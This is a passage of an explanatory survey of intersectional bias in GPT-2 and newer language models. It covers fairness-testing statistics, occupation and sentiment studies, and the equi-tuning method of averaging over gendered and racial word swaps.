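Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that their bounds are not very effective. Adding up the unfairness on each axis gave a better estimate, which on average came reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness for 12 sets of eight attributes from the 1990 US census. But this sum would be zero for the example, so a low estimate does not prove that the intersections are fair.

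### The number of intersections

With k axes of two categories each, there are 2^k intersections, and each intersection needs its own sample. The table shows the effect for one context of the regard test, such as occupation.

| Axes | Intersections | Total at 500 sentences each | Sentences each from a total of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,000 | 500 |
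| 5 | 32 | 16,000 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512,000 | about 4 |

These totals cover only full combinations such as "the gay Black woman". A test that also includes "the woman", "the Black woman" and every other partial description needs 3^k − 1 descriptions, or 26 for three axes. GPT-2 can write that many sentences with little compute, but the need for human ratings limits how many descriptions a test can cover. Those ratings matter because the regard classifier may itself be biased.

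Comparing more intersections also raises the chance of a false alarm. Eight intersections form 28 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a gap by luck, an unbiased model will produce 1.4 such gaps on average. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by 28. With 500 sentences per intersection and rates near one half, this raises the margin of error on a gap from 6.2 points to nearly ten. Restoring the 6.2-point margin would take about 1,270 sentences per intersection.

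It is even harder to show that Black women's treatment is more than the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. That requires comparing the gender gap among Black people with the gender gap among White people. In the example, the gap is 40 points against women among Black people and 10 points in women's favour among White people, a difference of 50 points. This difference is calculated from four estimated rates instead of two, so its margin of error is about 40 percent wider than that of a single gap.

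### Which intersections to test

Nobody can reasonably demand fairness for every possible subset of people because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one could then accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Somebody has to choose the categories, preferably before seeing the results.

The list of intersections can become long even with ordinary categories. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 intersections from three two-way attributes, one three-way attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, without including age. One could start with intersections where there is already evidence of harm, such as their European examples of Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in housing, and French people of Maghrebi origin, who face it in the job market. But this could miss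 a prejudice that a model has learned and nobody has studied.

Another option is to combine only some of the axes. Molina and Loiseau merge attributes step by step, as far as the data allow, choosing the merges that leave the attributes closest to independent of one another. Merging ten two-group axes into five pairs would require 20 samples instead of 1,024, but would still miss interactions between the pairs. With only three axes, merging saves few samples, so testing all eight intersections is better.

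### What to do about small samples

A small sample often can't show whether an intersectional group is at a disadvantage. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many negative outcomes are needed to show a disadvantage. If 30 percent of all outcomes are negative, a group of ten people needs at least six negative outcomes. If 90 percent are negative, the group needs at least 35 people, even if all of them have negative outcomes.

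The first case matches the example at the start of this section. If the true rate of negative sentences about Black women were 50 percent, a sample of ten would include six or more negative sentences only 38 percent of the time, so the test would usually miss a rate 20 points above the average.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses the opposite danger: developers who train a model to remove every gap will try to correct random variation, making the model worse for no benefit. Its method mostly penalizes gaps that exceed their margin of error, and the matching score counts only the part of a gap beyond that margin. With 500 sentences about Black women among 5,000, the example would score about 18 points. With ten among 100, it would score zero, although the model's bias is the same. Discounting gaps within the margin is sensible during training, but a score of zero does not show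 that the model is fair.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the treatment of small samples is also a moral question. One of their requirements, minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for some people than for others. The size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues fails this requirement because it allows a model to treat an intersection ten times as badly as one that is ten times larger. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population has no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues also object to the probabilistic definition of Molina and Loiseau because it allows severe discrimination as long as few people suffer it. Molina and Loiseau defended their definition by suggesting that a system which discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent, and that one might compensate that person directly. This defence is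 weak if the one in a thousand always belongs to the same minority.

A fairness measure should also not discourage people from collecting data. Suppose a model is 15 percent accurate for a minority and 85 percent accurate overall. If the minority makes up 1 percent of the data, the size-weighted score is 0.007. If researchers gather more data until the minority's share is 20 percent, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), and the model looks less fair although it has not changed. This problem arises only when the shares are taken from the data, so using known population shares would remove it.

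Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing whether a model treats everyone well enough, rather than equally. Suppose the standard is that at least 60 percent of the sentences about each intersection should be non-negative. Their optimist's test assumes that the model meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and their pessimist's test assumes that it doesn't. If five of ten sentences about Black women are negative, the 90 percent interval for the non-negative share is 24 to 76 percent. This interval includes 60 percent, so the model passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's. With 500 sentences and the same share, the interval is 46 to 54 percent, which is entirely below the standard, so the model fails both tests.

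A minimum standard can allow large gaps between groups. A model that met it with 61 percent for Black women and 95 percent for White men would pass, although this is plainly bias in the sense of a systematic difference. For GPT-2, the pessimist's burden of proof can also apply to gaps, so that the model counts as fair only if the whole margin of error around each gap lies within some small tolerance. That would be a harsh demand on a hospital or an employer with few records of Black women, but it is reasonable for a language model, because anyone who claims that GPT-2 treats Black women fairly can narrow the margin of error by having it write more sentences about them.

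## What GPT-2 writes about people at intersections

Two studies from 2021 each had GPT-2 write more than 100,000 sentences about people described by several attributes at once. Kirk and colleagues studied the jobs GPT-2 assigns to people, and Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues, in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, studied how positive its sentences are. In both, the separate attributes explain most of what GPT-2 writes about a combination, but a few combinations differ sharply from what those attributes suggest.

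### Which jobs GPT-2 gives people

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the sentence opening "The [X] [Y] works as a", where Y is "man" or "woman" and X is one of four ethnicities, five religions, two sexualities or two political affiliations. They also left X blank, as in "The woman works as a", to get a baseline. GPT-2 completed each of the 28 resulting openings 7,000 times at its default settings. Another 200,000 sentences began with a first name, as in "Karima works as a". These used 20 popular names for each gender from each of five world regions, with 1,000 sentences per name. The total is 396,000 sentences of at most ten words.

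Kirk and colleagues identified the jobs with a standard program for finding names and titles in text. It found no job in 10.6 percent of the sentences with descriptions and 19.6 percent of those with names. They also dropped jobs that appeared in fewer than 0.25 percent of the sentences, which left about 80 percent of the sample.

GPT-2 repeated the same few jobs more often for women than for men. Eight jobs made up half of the answers for "the woman", against 16 for "the man". The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all jobs are equally common and approaches 1 if a few jobs make up nearly all answers, was 0.951 for women and 0.933 for men. With a religion, ethnicity, sexuality or political label added, it ranged from 0.951 to 0.958 for women and from 0.929 to 0.942 for men. However, in a smaller check with 1,000 sentences per gender, GPT-2 gave women slightly more distinct job titles than men,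 250 against 228.

These are the most common jobs for five of the descriptions:

| Description | Five most common jobs |
|---|---|
| Woman | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6%, receptionist 5%, teacher 5% |
| White woman | waitress 17%, nurse 11%, maid 7%, teacher 5%, receptionist 4% |
| Black woman | waitress 18%, nurse 10%, maid 7%, prostitute 5%, teacher 4% |
| White man | waiter 6%, security guard 6%, janitor 5%, mechanic 4%, bartender 4% |
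| Black man | security guard 8%, waiter 7%, bartender 5%, janitor 5%, mechanic 4% |

The lists for White and Black women are almost the same, except that the list for Black women has "prostitute" instead of "receptionist". This difference would be small in a comparison of whole job distributions, although it is the most insulting one in the table.

### How much the second attribute adds

To separate the effects of the attributes, Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions, one for each common job within each kind of attribute. For a job and the attribute "Black", the equation has this form, where p is the probability that GPT-2 names the job:

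log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γ × Black + δ × (woman × Black)

The reference person is "the man", with no ethnicity given. Suppose that "woman" doubles the odds of a job and "Black" triples them. Without the interaction term δ, the equation predicts that the odds for a Black woman are six times the reference odds. δ measures how far GPT-2 departs from that prediction, and it can't be worked out from the two attributes separately.

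Adding gender to a regression that already included the other attribute raised the explained variation, measured by pseudo-R², by 3.3 percentage points on average, and adding interactions between the two raised it by another 0.4 points. Pseudo-R² compares the regression's fit with that of an equation that includes no information about the person. Gender was statistically significant for 59 to 71 percent of the jobs, depending on the attribute it was paired with, and interactions were significant in roughly a third of cases.

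Gender leads partly because Kirk and colleagues counted "waiter" and "waitress" as different jobs, and English has no such pairs for race. A large interaction in a few jobs also barely affects the averages, because they cover many jobs.

Among the 55 jobs in the ethnicity regressions, the interaction for Hispanic women was significant in 38 percent and the one for Black women in 36 percent, or about 20 jobs each, compared with 16 percent for White women. At the 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results per group. Interactions are therefore common, but they may be small, because with 7,000 sentences per description even a small one can be significant.

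Some individual cases are large:

- GPT-2 associated women of every ethnicity with "prostitute", but among men only Black men.
- "Waitress" was among the five most common jobs for gay men, at 4 percent.
- Massage therapists, counsellors and graphic designers were almost all lesbian women.
- Maids made up 18 percent of the jobs for Hindu women, three times the share for women in general.

Political labels mattered less in combination with gender, and first names hardly mattered at all. For male and female names from every region, the most common jobs were ones like writer, consultant and journalist. GPT-2 may connect names only weakly with gender or origin. Alternatively, the prompt's wording may lead to these jobs, since "Karima works as a", unlike "The Muslim woman works as a", sounds like an author's biography. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no prompt combined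 a name with the wording of the other template.

### GPT-2 and the American labour market

Kirk and colleagues then asked whether GPT-2's stereotypes are worse than reality. They took its 50 most common jobs, matched 44 of them to categories in the 2019 US labour statistics and compared the share of workers from each demographic group. GPT-2's shares were fairly close to the real ones, though they made jobs look somewhat less segregated by gender than they are. GPT-2 overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where women are less than a quarter of real workers, and understated it by 6.5 points where they are more than three quarters.

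Kirk and colleagues suggest that unusual cases, such as a woman plumber, may attract more writing than ordinary ones. Another possible explanation is that random errors pull the extremes towards the middle. If 3 percent of the workers in a job are women, for example, a guess can be far too high but at most three points too low.

The comparison is weakest for the intersections. Kirk and colleagues used statistics that don't cross gender with ethnicity, so they assumed that the share of women is the same in every ethnicity. Suppose that 90 percent of the workers in some job are women and 12 percent are Black. The assumption puts Black women at 10.8 percent of the workers, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 12 percent. Because the benchmark for Black women is calculated from separate figures for gender and ethnicity, it can't show whether GPT-2 reflects their actual share of the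 workers.

The weighting also makes GPT-2 look more accurate. GPT-2 wrote the same number of sentences about each description, so Kirk and colleagues scaled the results to the real workforce. A sentence about a White woman therefore counts about six times as much as one about a Black woman. With this weighting, a model that ignored ethnicity would give every job the average ethnic make-up of the workforce, which is roughly right for many jobs. Kirk and colleagues report especially small errors for Asian and Black workers, but these workers hold small shares of most jobs, so errors in those shares are bound to be small. The rank correlation between GPT-2's shares and the real ones, however, was lower for Black workers (0.50) and Asian workers (0.43) than for White workers (0.66).

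GPT-2 is much worse at matching how the members of one demographic group are spread over jobs. The five jobs it gives women most often cover 41 percent of them, while the top five in the statistics cover 17 percent. For men the figures are 24 and 14 percent. (The paper's text gives 10 for the last figure, but the numbers in its table add up to 14.) GPT-2 gives 11 percent of women the job of nurse, while about 4 percent have it in reality. It can still get the share of women among nurses right, because that share depends only on how the rate for women compares with the rate for men.

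Even a perfect match with labour statistics would not show that GPT-2 is fair, because those statistics reflect past discrimination, among other things. A model that exactly matched the General Motors plant's records from before 1970 would have described every Black woman as a janitor, and an employer who used it to screen applicants would have continued to hire Black women only for that job. A match does show that a pattern in the model's text is real and not exaggerated, which matters if someone wants the model to describe the world as it is. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a language model should reflect such patterns or correct them. The answer probably depends on what the model is used for, since historical research and hiring have different requirements.

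The comparison with labour statistics also leaves out some of the worst associations. The statistics have no entry for "prostitute", so that job had to be dropped, and they don't cover religion or sexuality in enough detail. Kirk and colleagues did make a rough estimate for Buddhist men, 4 percent of whom GPT-2 describes as monks. For that share to be accurate in the United States, each of the country's roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres would need more than 70 monks.

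### Can the combined effect be predicted?

Magee and colleagues combined gender, religion and disability, which are not the same three axes that the symmetry work uses. They crossed four gender terms (man, woman, transgender person and person) with six religious labels or none, and with nine disability terms or none, to make 280 prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man". Four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, each wrote 100 sentences per prompt. A classifier scored every sentence for sentiment, not regard, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

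The average score was 0.28. Among single terms, "Muslim" scored lowest at 0.21, followed by "man" and "disabled" at 0.22. Of the prompts that named all three attributes, 19 scored significantly lower than the average for each of their terms. Magee and colleagues report this as 8.8 percent of 252 prompts, but 19 is 8.8 percent of 216, which is also the number of three-attribute combinations. Only two prompts, "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman", scored significantly lower than each of their terms and each pair of those terms.

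Scoring lower than each part is not in itself a sign of interaction, because separate penalties that simply add up have the same effect. The published averages allow a direct check. "Man" is 0.06 below the overall average, "disabled" 0.06 and "Muslim" 0.07, so adding the three differences predicts 0.28 − 0.19 = 0.09 for "A disabled Muslim man". The actual score was 0.10. The same sum for other prompts gives:

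| Prompt | Sum of separate effects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A disabled Muslim person | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| A disabled Muslim woman | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| A deaf Muslim man | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| A deaf Hindu woman | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A blind Hindu woman | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The sum is within three points of the actual score for 15 of the 19 prompts. The largest error is six points, for "A blind Hindu woman". Each score is based on 800 sentences, so the margin of error for this prompt is at most about 2.5 points. But the prompt is also one of the most extreme of over 200 combinations, and extreme results tend to be partly due to chance. These numbers fit Magee and colleagues' conclusion that single categories predict most intersectional bias and that the exceptions are rare but important.

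Even when average sentiment scores are predictable, they don't show what the sentences are about. When Magee and colleagues looked for recurring topics in the sentences about "A blind Muslim man", they found police, arrests, attacks and mosques, but nothing about blindness, so one attribute had displaced another. Sentences about "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" were mostly about hospitals and illness.

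The rankings also depended on how the prompt began. In the smallest GPT-2, adding "Once upon a time," to the start moved "man" from the lowest-scoring gender term to the highest, while "Muslim" remained the lowest-scoring religious term. As model size increased, the gap between "Muslim" and no religious label did not change significantly, and the gap between "man" and "person" grew.

Neither study covers all the intersections that matter for the symmetry method. Kirk and colleagues paired gender with one other attribute at a time, and Magee and colleagues left out race and sexual orientation, so neither has results for gay Black women, for example.

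### Newer models

The GPT-2 results do not indicate how current models treat people. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find gaps between groups that vary in size, and often in direction, across models and tasks. Most of the models tested in those studies are now at least a year old.

GPT-2 and newer models have been tested on some of the same clinical cases about pain treatment. Earlier researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a set of these cases, called Q-Pain, and found significant differences in treatment between combinations of race and gender. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 50 of the Q-Pain cases and six new ones to 17 newer models, changing only the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity differed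 by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

The results for opioid prescriptions are less certain. In a first round with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

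Other tasks do show gaps. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues adds attributes to existing test items. In one of its tasks, models continue a text, and a second model scores the continuation for bias from 0 to 100. The table shows how the score changed when "White" or "Black" was added to items about gender, according to two judges. Positive numbers mean more bias.

| Model | "White", GPT-5.2 judging | "White", DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging | "Black", GPT-5.2 judging | "Black", DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging |
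|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +9.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +9.0 | +6.6 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.9 | +2.5 | −9.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | +7.5 | +3.4 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +11.4 | +4.2 | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.8 | +8.7 | −3.8 | −6.5 |

For all six models, both judges found more bias after "White" was added. When "Black" was added, they disagreed about whether bias rose or fell in four of the six, although they scored the same texts. A claim that these models write more biased text about Black women than about women in general would therefore depend on the judge.

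The pattern changes again when the models have to recognize biased text instead of writing it. Adding "Black" to the gender items raised the scores of nine out of ten models and left the tenth unchanged, while adding "White" raised five models' scores and lowered four. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "Black" raised the score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "White" lowered it by 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether adding any word would have such effects. In a task where five models chose the less biased of several options, "Black" raised the average score by 0.10 and "White" by 0.02, while the neutral word "standing" lowered it by less than 0.01. On average, then, the race words have an effect beyond that of simply adding a word, though the two Qwen models' scores barely changed with any of the three.

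*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a well-known bias test. Some questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown". For instance, a Black man and a White woman walk past, and the question is which of them was trying to buy drugs. When the people differed in race and gender, five of the models correctly declined to guess at least 99 percent of the time, while the small Llama 3 did so only 24 percent of the time. When the people differed in race and social class, the same five models declined 82 to 91 percent of the time.

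Other questions do contain the answer. For race and class, all six models were right more often when the answer fitted a stereotype, by 10 to 18 percentage points. Boufaied and colleagues report the reverse for race and gender in five of the six models, but that result is doubtful. In their table, the columns for the bias score and for accuracy on answers that contradict a stereotype are identical in all six rows. Two different measures are unlikely to match that closely, so one column may be a copy of the other.

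Hiring studies disagree about which groups models favour. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o evaluate résumés. According to the researchers' summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found that Black men did especially badly, but the three models they tested mostly preferred men. The University of Washington reports that these models favoured women's names only 11 percent of the time and never ranked Black men's names above White men's. In another study, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*, models rated women and people of colour above White men.

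In both studies that single out an intersection, the disadvantaged group is Black men. A test only for harm to Black women would not have detected this.

Models may also treat people differently depending on whether a prompt states their identity or only implies it. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. When the models had to infer the identity, they more often switched to the option that harmed the person, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Shafiei and colleagues think that models have learned to be careful when they see an explicit demographic label. Solving a puzzle first could also affect a decision, but the shift remained when the researchers counted only cases where the model had identified the people correctly. Not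 every model followed the pattern, and GPT-4o became more favourable to women.

Explicit labels brought out stereotypes in GPT-2, while names produced much the same jobs for everyone. A prompt such as "The Black woman worked as" is therefore a good way to find bias in GPT-2, but it could miss bias in a model trained to be careful with such words. Such hidden bias does not always appear, though. Young and Matthews also ran their pain cases with names in place of labels, and again no difference remained after the correction.

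## Removing bias on one axis by averaging over word swaps

GPT-2 gives "nurse" different probabilities after "The man worked as a" and "The woman worked as a". Basu and colleagues make the two equal by running the model on both prompts and averaging its outputs, a method they call equi-tuning. They did not retrain GPT-2, so its parameters are the ones OpenAI released. With two categories on the axis, the method takes two forward passes per token instead of one, and its main side effect is on pronouns.

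### Word swaps as a symmetry group

The symmetry group for gender has two operations. The first, written e, changes nothing. The second, written g, swaps each word on a list with its partner, such as "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". Applying g twice restores the original text, so g is its own inverse. The formal definition of a group also requires that the result of three operations in a row is the same however they are bracketed.

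A group action specifies what each operation does to a particular kind of object. Basu and colleagues need two actions, one on texts and one on GPT-2's output probabilities. The first replaces every listed word in a text with its partner under g, so "he is playing chess" becomes "she is playing chess". The second swaps the probabilities of listed partners and leaves the rest unchanged.

A model M is equivariant if, for every text x and every operation g,

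M(gx) = g M(x)

A model is equivariant if swapping words before running it gives the same result as swapping them afterwards. The idea comes from image processing, where rotating a photograph should also rotate the outlines that a program draws around the objects in it. GPT-2 is not equivariant, because replacing "man" with "woman" also changes the probability of "nurse".

With more than two categories, Basu and colleagues use a cyclic shift, which replaces each category with the next one on the list and the last with the first. Vlasenko, Divák and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with the list Black, White, Asian in *(Even More) Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2024). One shift turns "Black" into "White", two turn it into "Asian", and three restore it, so the group has three operations and the inverse of one shift is two shifts.

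The cyclic shift misses some word swaps when a text mentions two people from different groups. Shifting "The White man hired the Black man" produces sentences about an Asian man hiring a White man and a Black man hiring an Asian man. It never produces "The Black man hired the White man", so the model may still continue that sentence differently. Including it requires averaging over all six permutations of the three words, which takes six forward passes instead of three. With two categories, this problem does not arise because the single swap exchanges the two roles.

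### Fairness as a symmetry

Basu and colleagues call a model group-theoretically fair if, for every operation g, every prompt X₁ and every continuation X₂,

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁)

The meaning of this condition depends on which of the two texts contains listed words. Words that the swap leaves alone are neutral words.

| Prompt | Continuation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| gendered | neutral | "engineer" is as likely after "The man became an" as after "The woman became an" |
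| neutral | gendered | "he" is as likely as "she" after "The doctor said that" |
| gendered | gendered | "dad" is as likely after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a" |

An equivariant model meets the condition for every next token, and therefore for whole sentences, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. This condition is much stricter than the regard test, which compares averages over a few prompts. Kirk and colleagues left open whether a model should reflect the world or correct it, but this condition requires correcting it. After "The nurse said that", a fair model in this sense must give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, even though most nurses are women.

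An earlier definition by Yeo and Chen, as Basu and colleagues describe it, requires a model to write similar sentences after prompts about different demographic groups. Using this definition requires a way to measure how similar two sentences are without erasing real differences between the groups. Swapping words avoids this problem because the list of partner words already determines which differences may remain.

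The condition only compares demographic groups with one another. It sets no standard for how well the model treats any of them, so a model that insulted every group in the same words would satisfy it.

### How equi-tuning works

Equi-tuning turns a model M into an equivariant model M_G with the formula

M_G(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ g⁻¹ M(gx)

The sum runs over every operation in the group G, and |G| is the number of operations. For each operation, the software swaps the words in the prompt, runs GPT-2 and undoes the swap in the output. It then averages the outputs, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

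Suppose that only four words can come next, with "he" and "she" as partners and "doctor" and "nurse" as neutral words. These invented probabilities show the calculation:

| Next word | GPT-2 after "man" | GPT-2 after "woman" | "Woman" output, swapped back | New model after "man" | New model after "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
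| doctor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The fifth column is the average of the second and fourth. "Doctor" and "nurse" now have a probability of 0.20 after either prompt, while "he" still goes with "man" and "she" with "woman". The pronouns still match because the software undoes the swap before averaging. If it averaged the second and third columns directly, "he" and "she" would both have a probability of 0.30.

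To see why the result is always equivariant, give the new model a prompt hx that some operation h has already changed:

M_G(hx) = (1/|G|) × Σ g⁻¹ M(ghx)

If k = gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, and k runs through the whole group as g does. The sum therefore becomes h × (1/|G|) × Σ k⁻¹ M(kx), which is h M_G(x). With two categories, "The man" and "The woman" lead to the same two runs of GPT-2, and only the final placement of the pronoun probabilities differs.

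Basu and colleagues arrived at the formula by looking for the equivariant model closest to the original. They add up the squared distances between the two models' outputs over all swapped versions of a prompt:

Σ ‖M(gx) − M_G(gx)‖²

Swapping the same entries in two lists does not change the distance between them, so for an equivariant M_G this equals Σ ‖g⁻¹M(gx) − M_G(x)‖². The average of a set of points minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. This average is also equivariant, so it is the best choice. In the example, moving the two values for "doctor" from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.20 gives a sum of squared distances of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Moving both to 0.25 would give 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025.

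The distribution closest in squared distance may not produce the best text. Squared distance treats a drop in a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.20 the same as a drop from 0.11 to 0.01. Perplexity uses logarithms, so it penalizes the second drop about six times as heavily when that token is the correct one.

Basu and colleagues explain the method with probabilities, but according to Vlasenko and colleagues, the software averages logits, the raw scores that GPT-2 converts into probabilities. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. In the example, "doctor" and "nurse" would get 0.18 instead of 0.20, and the more likely pronoun 0.53 instead of 0.50. The outputs remain equivariant because the conversion treats all tokens alike.

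### The problem with "her"

The swaps have to be reversible, so each listed word needs exactly one partner. "Her" has two partners, "his" (as in "her car") and "him" (as in "saw her"). If g turned both into "her", the software could not determine which one to restore, so Basu and colleagues left these words out of the gender swaps. The strict version of the method counts every unlisted word as neutral, so it treats "his", "him" and "her" as neutral, like "doctor".

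The new model gives a neutral word w the same probability after either prompt:

P_G(w | man) = P_G(w | woman) = ½ × [P(w | man) + P(w | woman)]

Suppose GPT-2 gives "his" a probability of 0.40 and "her" 0.02 after "The man sold", and the reverse after "The woman sold". Averaging gives both words 0.21 after either prompt. The model is then as likely to write "The man sold her" as "The man sold his", although "he" and "she" still agree with the noun because they, unlike "his" and "her", are swapped.

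The leftover pronouns also distort later forward passes. Once the text reads "The man sold his car because", its swapped copy reads "The woman sold his car because", which describes a different situation, and GPT-2's prediction for that copy goes into the average.

The race list contains only the pair "Black" and "White", and the sexual orientation list only "gay" and "straight". Treating pronouns as neutral does no harm with these lists, because "his" is a likely word after both "The gay man sold" and "The straight man sold", so it stays likely after averaging.

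### The relaxed version

Basu and colleagues address this by adding a third class, general words, which they exempt from the symmetry. For these words, the model uses GPT-2's probabilities after the original prompt, without averaging. In the relaxed version for gender, the only equality words are "man" and "woman", the general words are "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him", and all other words are neutral. After "The man sold", the probability of "his" therefore stays at 0.40 and that of "her" at 0.02.

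The exemption weakens the guarantee so that equality holds for individual neutral and equality words but not for whole sentences, because a sentence may contain general words. Bias can return once the model has written a pronoun. For example, "The man said he was a" and "The woman said she was a" are no longer swapped versions of each other, since the relaxed swap changes the noun but not the pronoun. "Doctor" can then be more likely after the first than after the second.

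Even single words get only approximately equal probabilities if the general words have different total probabilities after the two prompts. Suppose pronouns account for 60 percent after "man" and 50 percent after "woman". The averaged probabilities of all the other words add up to 45 percent, so the totals are 105 and 95 percent, and the software has to rescale them to 100 percent before drawing a token. A general word with an average of 20 percent then gets about 19 percent after "man" and 21 percent after "woman".

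The short list of general words also creates new oddities. "Himself", "herself", "father" and "mother" are not on it, so they count as neutral and lose their agreement with the noun. "Waitress", GPT-2's most common job for women, is also neutral, so the relaxed model should write "The man works as a waitress" about as often as "The woman works as a waitress". Basu and colleagues say that users can exempt more words, and leave finding the best lists to later work. Exempting "waitress" restores ordinary English, but it also leaves the model assigning that job mainly to women. Swapping it with "waiter" would be better, since that keeps the English correct and makes "waiter" as likely for a man as "waitress" is for a woman.

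### Effect on the quality of the text

Basu and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-103. The original GPT-2 scored 28.26. (This is lower than the 37.5 that Radford and colleagues reported for the same model, probably because the two studies averaged over different units.)

| Axis | Strict version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 29.59 | 28.27 |
| Race | 28.26 | 28.27 |
| Sexual orientation | 28.27 | 28.27 |

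Only the strict gender version is noticeably worse, by 4.7 percent. On WikiText-2, a smaller collection, its perplexity rose from 23.85 to 24.82, while the relaxed version scored 23.86. Basu and colleagues attribute the rise to how hard it is to sort gendered words into equality and neutral words, and they recommend the relaxed version where sorting is hard. The pronoun problem is surely part of the explanation, but the relaxed version also swaps far fewer words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise comes from pronouns.

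The nearly unchanged perplexity scores are limited evidence that the method preserves text quality. If a passage contains no listed words, its swapped copy is identical, and averaging can change only the probabilities of the listed words themselves. Most Wikipedia passages mention neither "gay" nor "straight", so the perplexity for sexual orientation would barely change even if the method ruined every sentence about gay people. A better test would compute perplexity only on passages that contain the swapped words. Basu and colleagues also read samples and found no detectable difference in quality, which is more relevant but less systematic evidence.

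### Effect on regard

In the regard test, both versions narrowed the gaps between men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. Basu and colleagues show the results as bar charts without printed values.

This outcome follows from the construction of the strict version, which gives the two demographic groups the same sentences with the same probabilities, apart from the swapped words. The test is more informative for the relaxed version, where bias could return through the pronouns. The smaller gaps suggest that this did not happen on a large scale within 15 tokens.

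Vlasenko and colleagues repeated the race test with the respect prompts and got very similar results. When they added "Asian" as a third category, the regard for Asian people moved only slightly towards that for the other two groups.

Vlasenko and colleagues also found an error in the original code, which swapped the output forwards instead of backwards. This makes no difference with two categories, because the swap is its own inverse, but it breaks equivariance with three. Correcting the error hardly changed the regard labels, probably because it only misplaces the probabilities of the words "Black", "White" and "Asian", which rarely appear in short continuations. The regard test can therefore miss a failure of equivariance, and directly comparing the output probabilities for swapped prompts would be a better check.

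### Spreading negativity

Averaging removes a gap partly by making the better-treated demographic group's sentences worse. In a follow-up paper, Basu and colleagues report that equi-tuning shifts negativity from one demographic group to the other, which they call undesirable. Equi-tuning also reduced the share of positive sentences on the occupation prompts.

The samples in the first paper illustrate this. The original GPT-2 produced one negative sentence about the straight man and four about the gay man. The relaxed version produced three and two, so the total stayed at five. The samples are too few to measure the effect, but they fit what one would expect from averaging.

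The new level need not lie halfway between the old ones, because equi-tuning averages the probabilities of single tokens, and the probability of a sentence is a product of these averages. Suppose that GPT-2 always continues "The man was" with "tough but kind" and "The woman was" with "gentle and wise", but that given "The woman was tough", it would continue "and cruel". The original model never writes anything negative about either. The averaged model starts with "tough" half the time and continues half of those sentences with "and cruel", so a quarter of its sentences about both men and women are negative. This example is extreme, but it shows that equi-tuning can in principle make the text more negative about both groups.

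### Choosing the better version

The follow-up paper also gives evidence that plain averaging can work badly without retraining, this time from another task, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A small language network that had seen "jump" only on its own got none of the longer jump commands right. Averaging over a swap of "jump" and "run" raised its accuracy to only 7 percent, and further training then raised it to 98 percent. Basu and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model handles some swapped versions of an input better than others, so an equal average mixes good outputs with bad ones.

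Their more general method, λ-equitune, gives each version a weight λ:

M_G(x) = Σ λ(gx) g⁻¹ M(gx) / Σ λ(gx)

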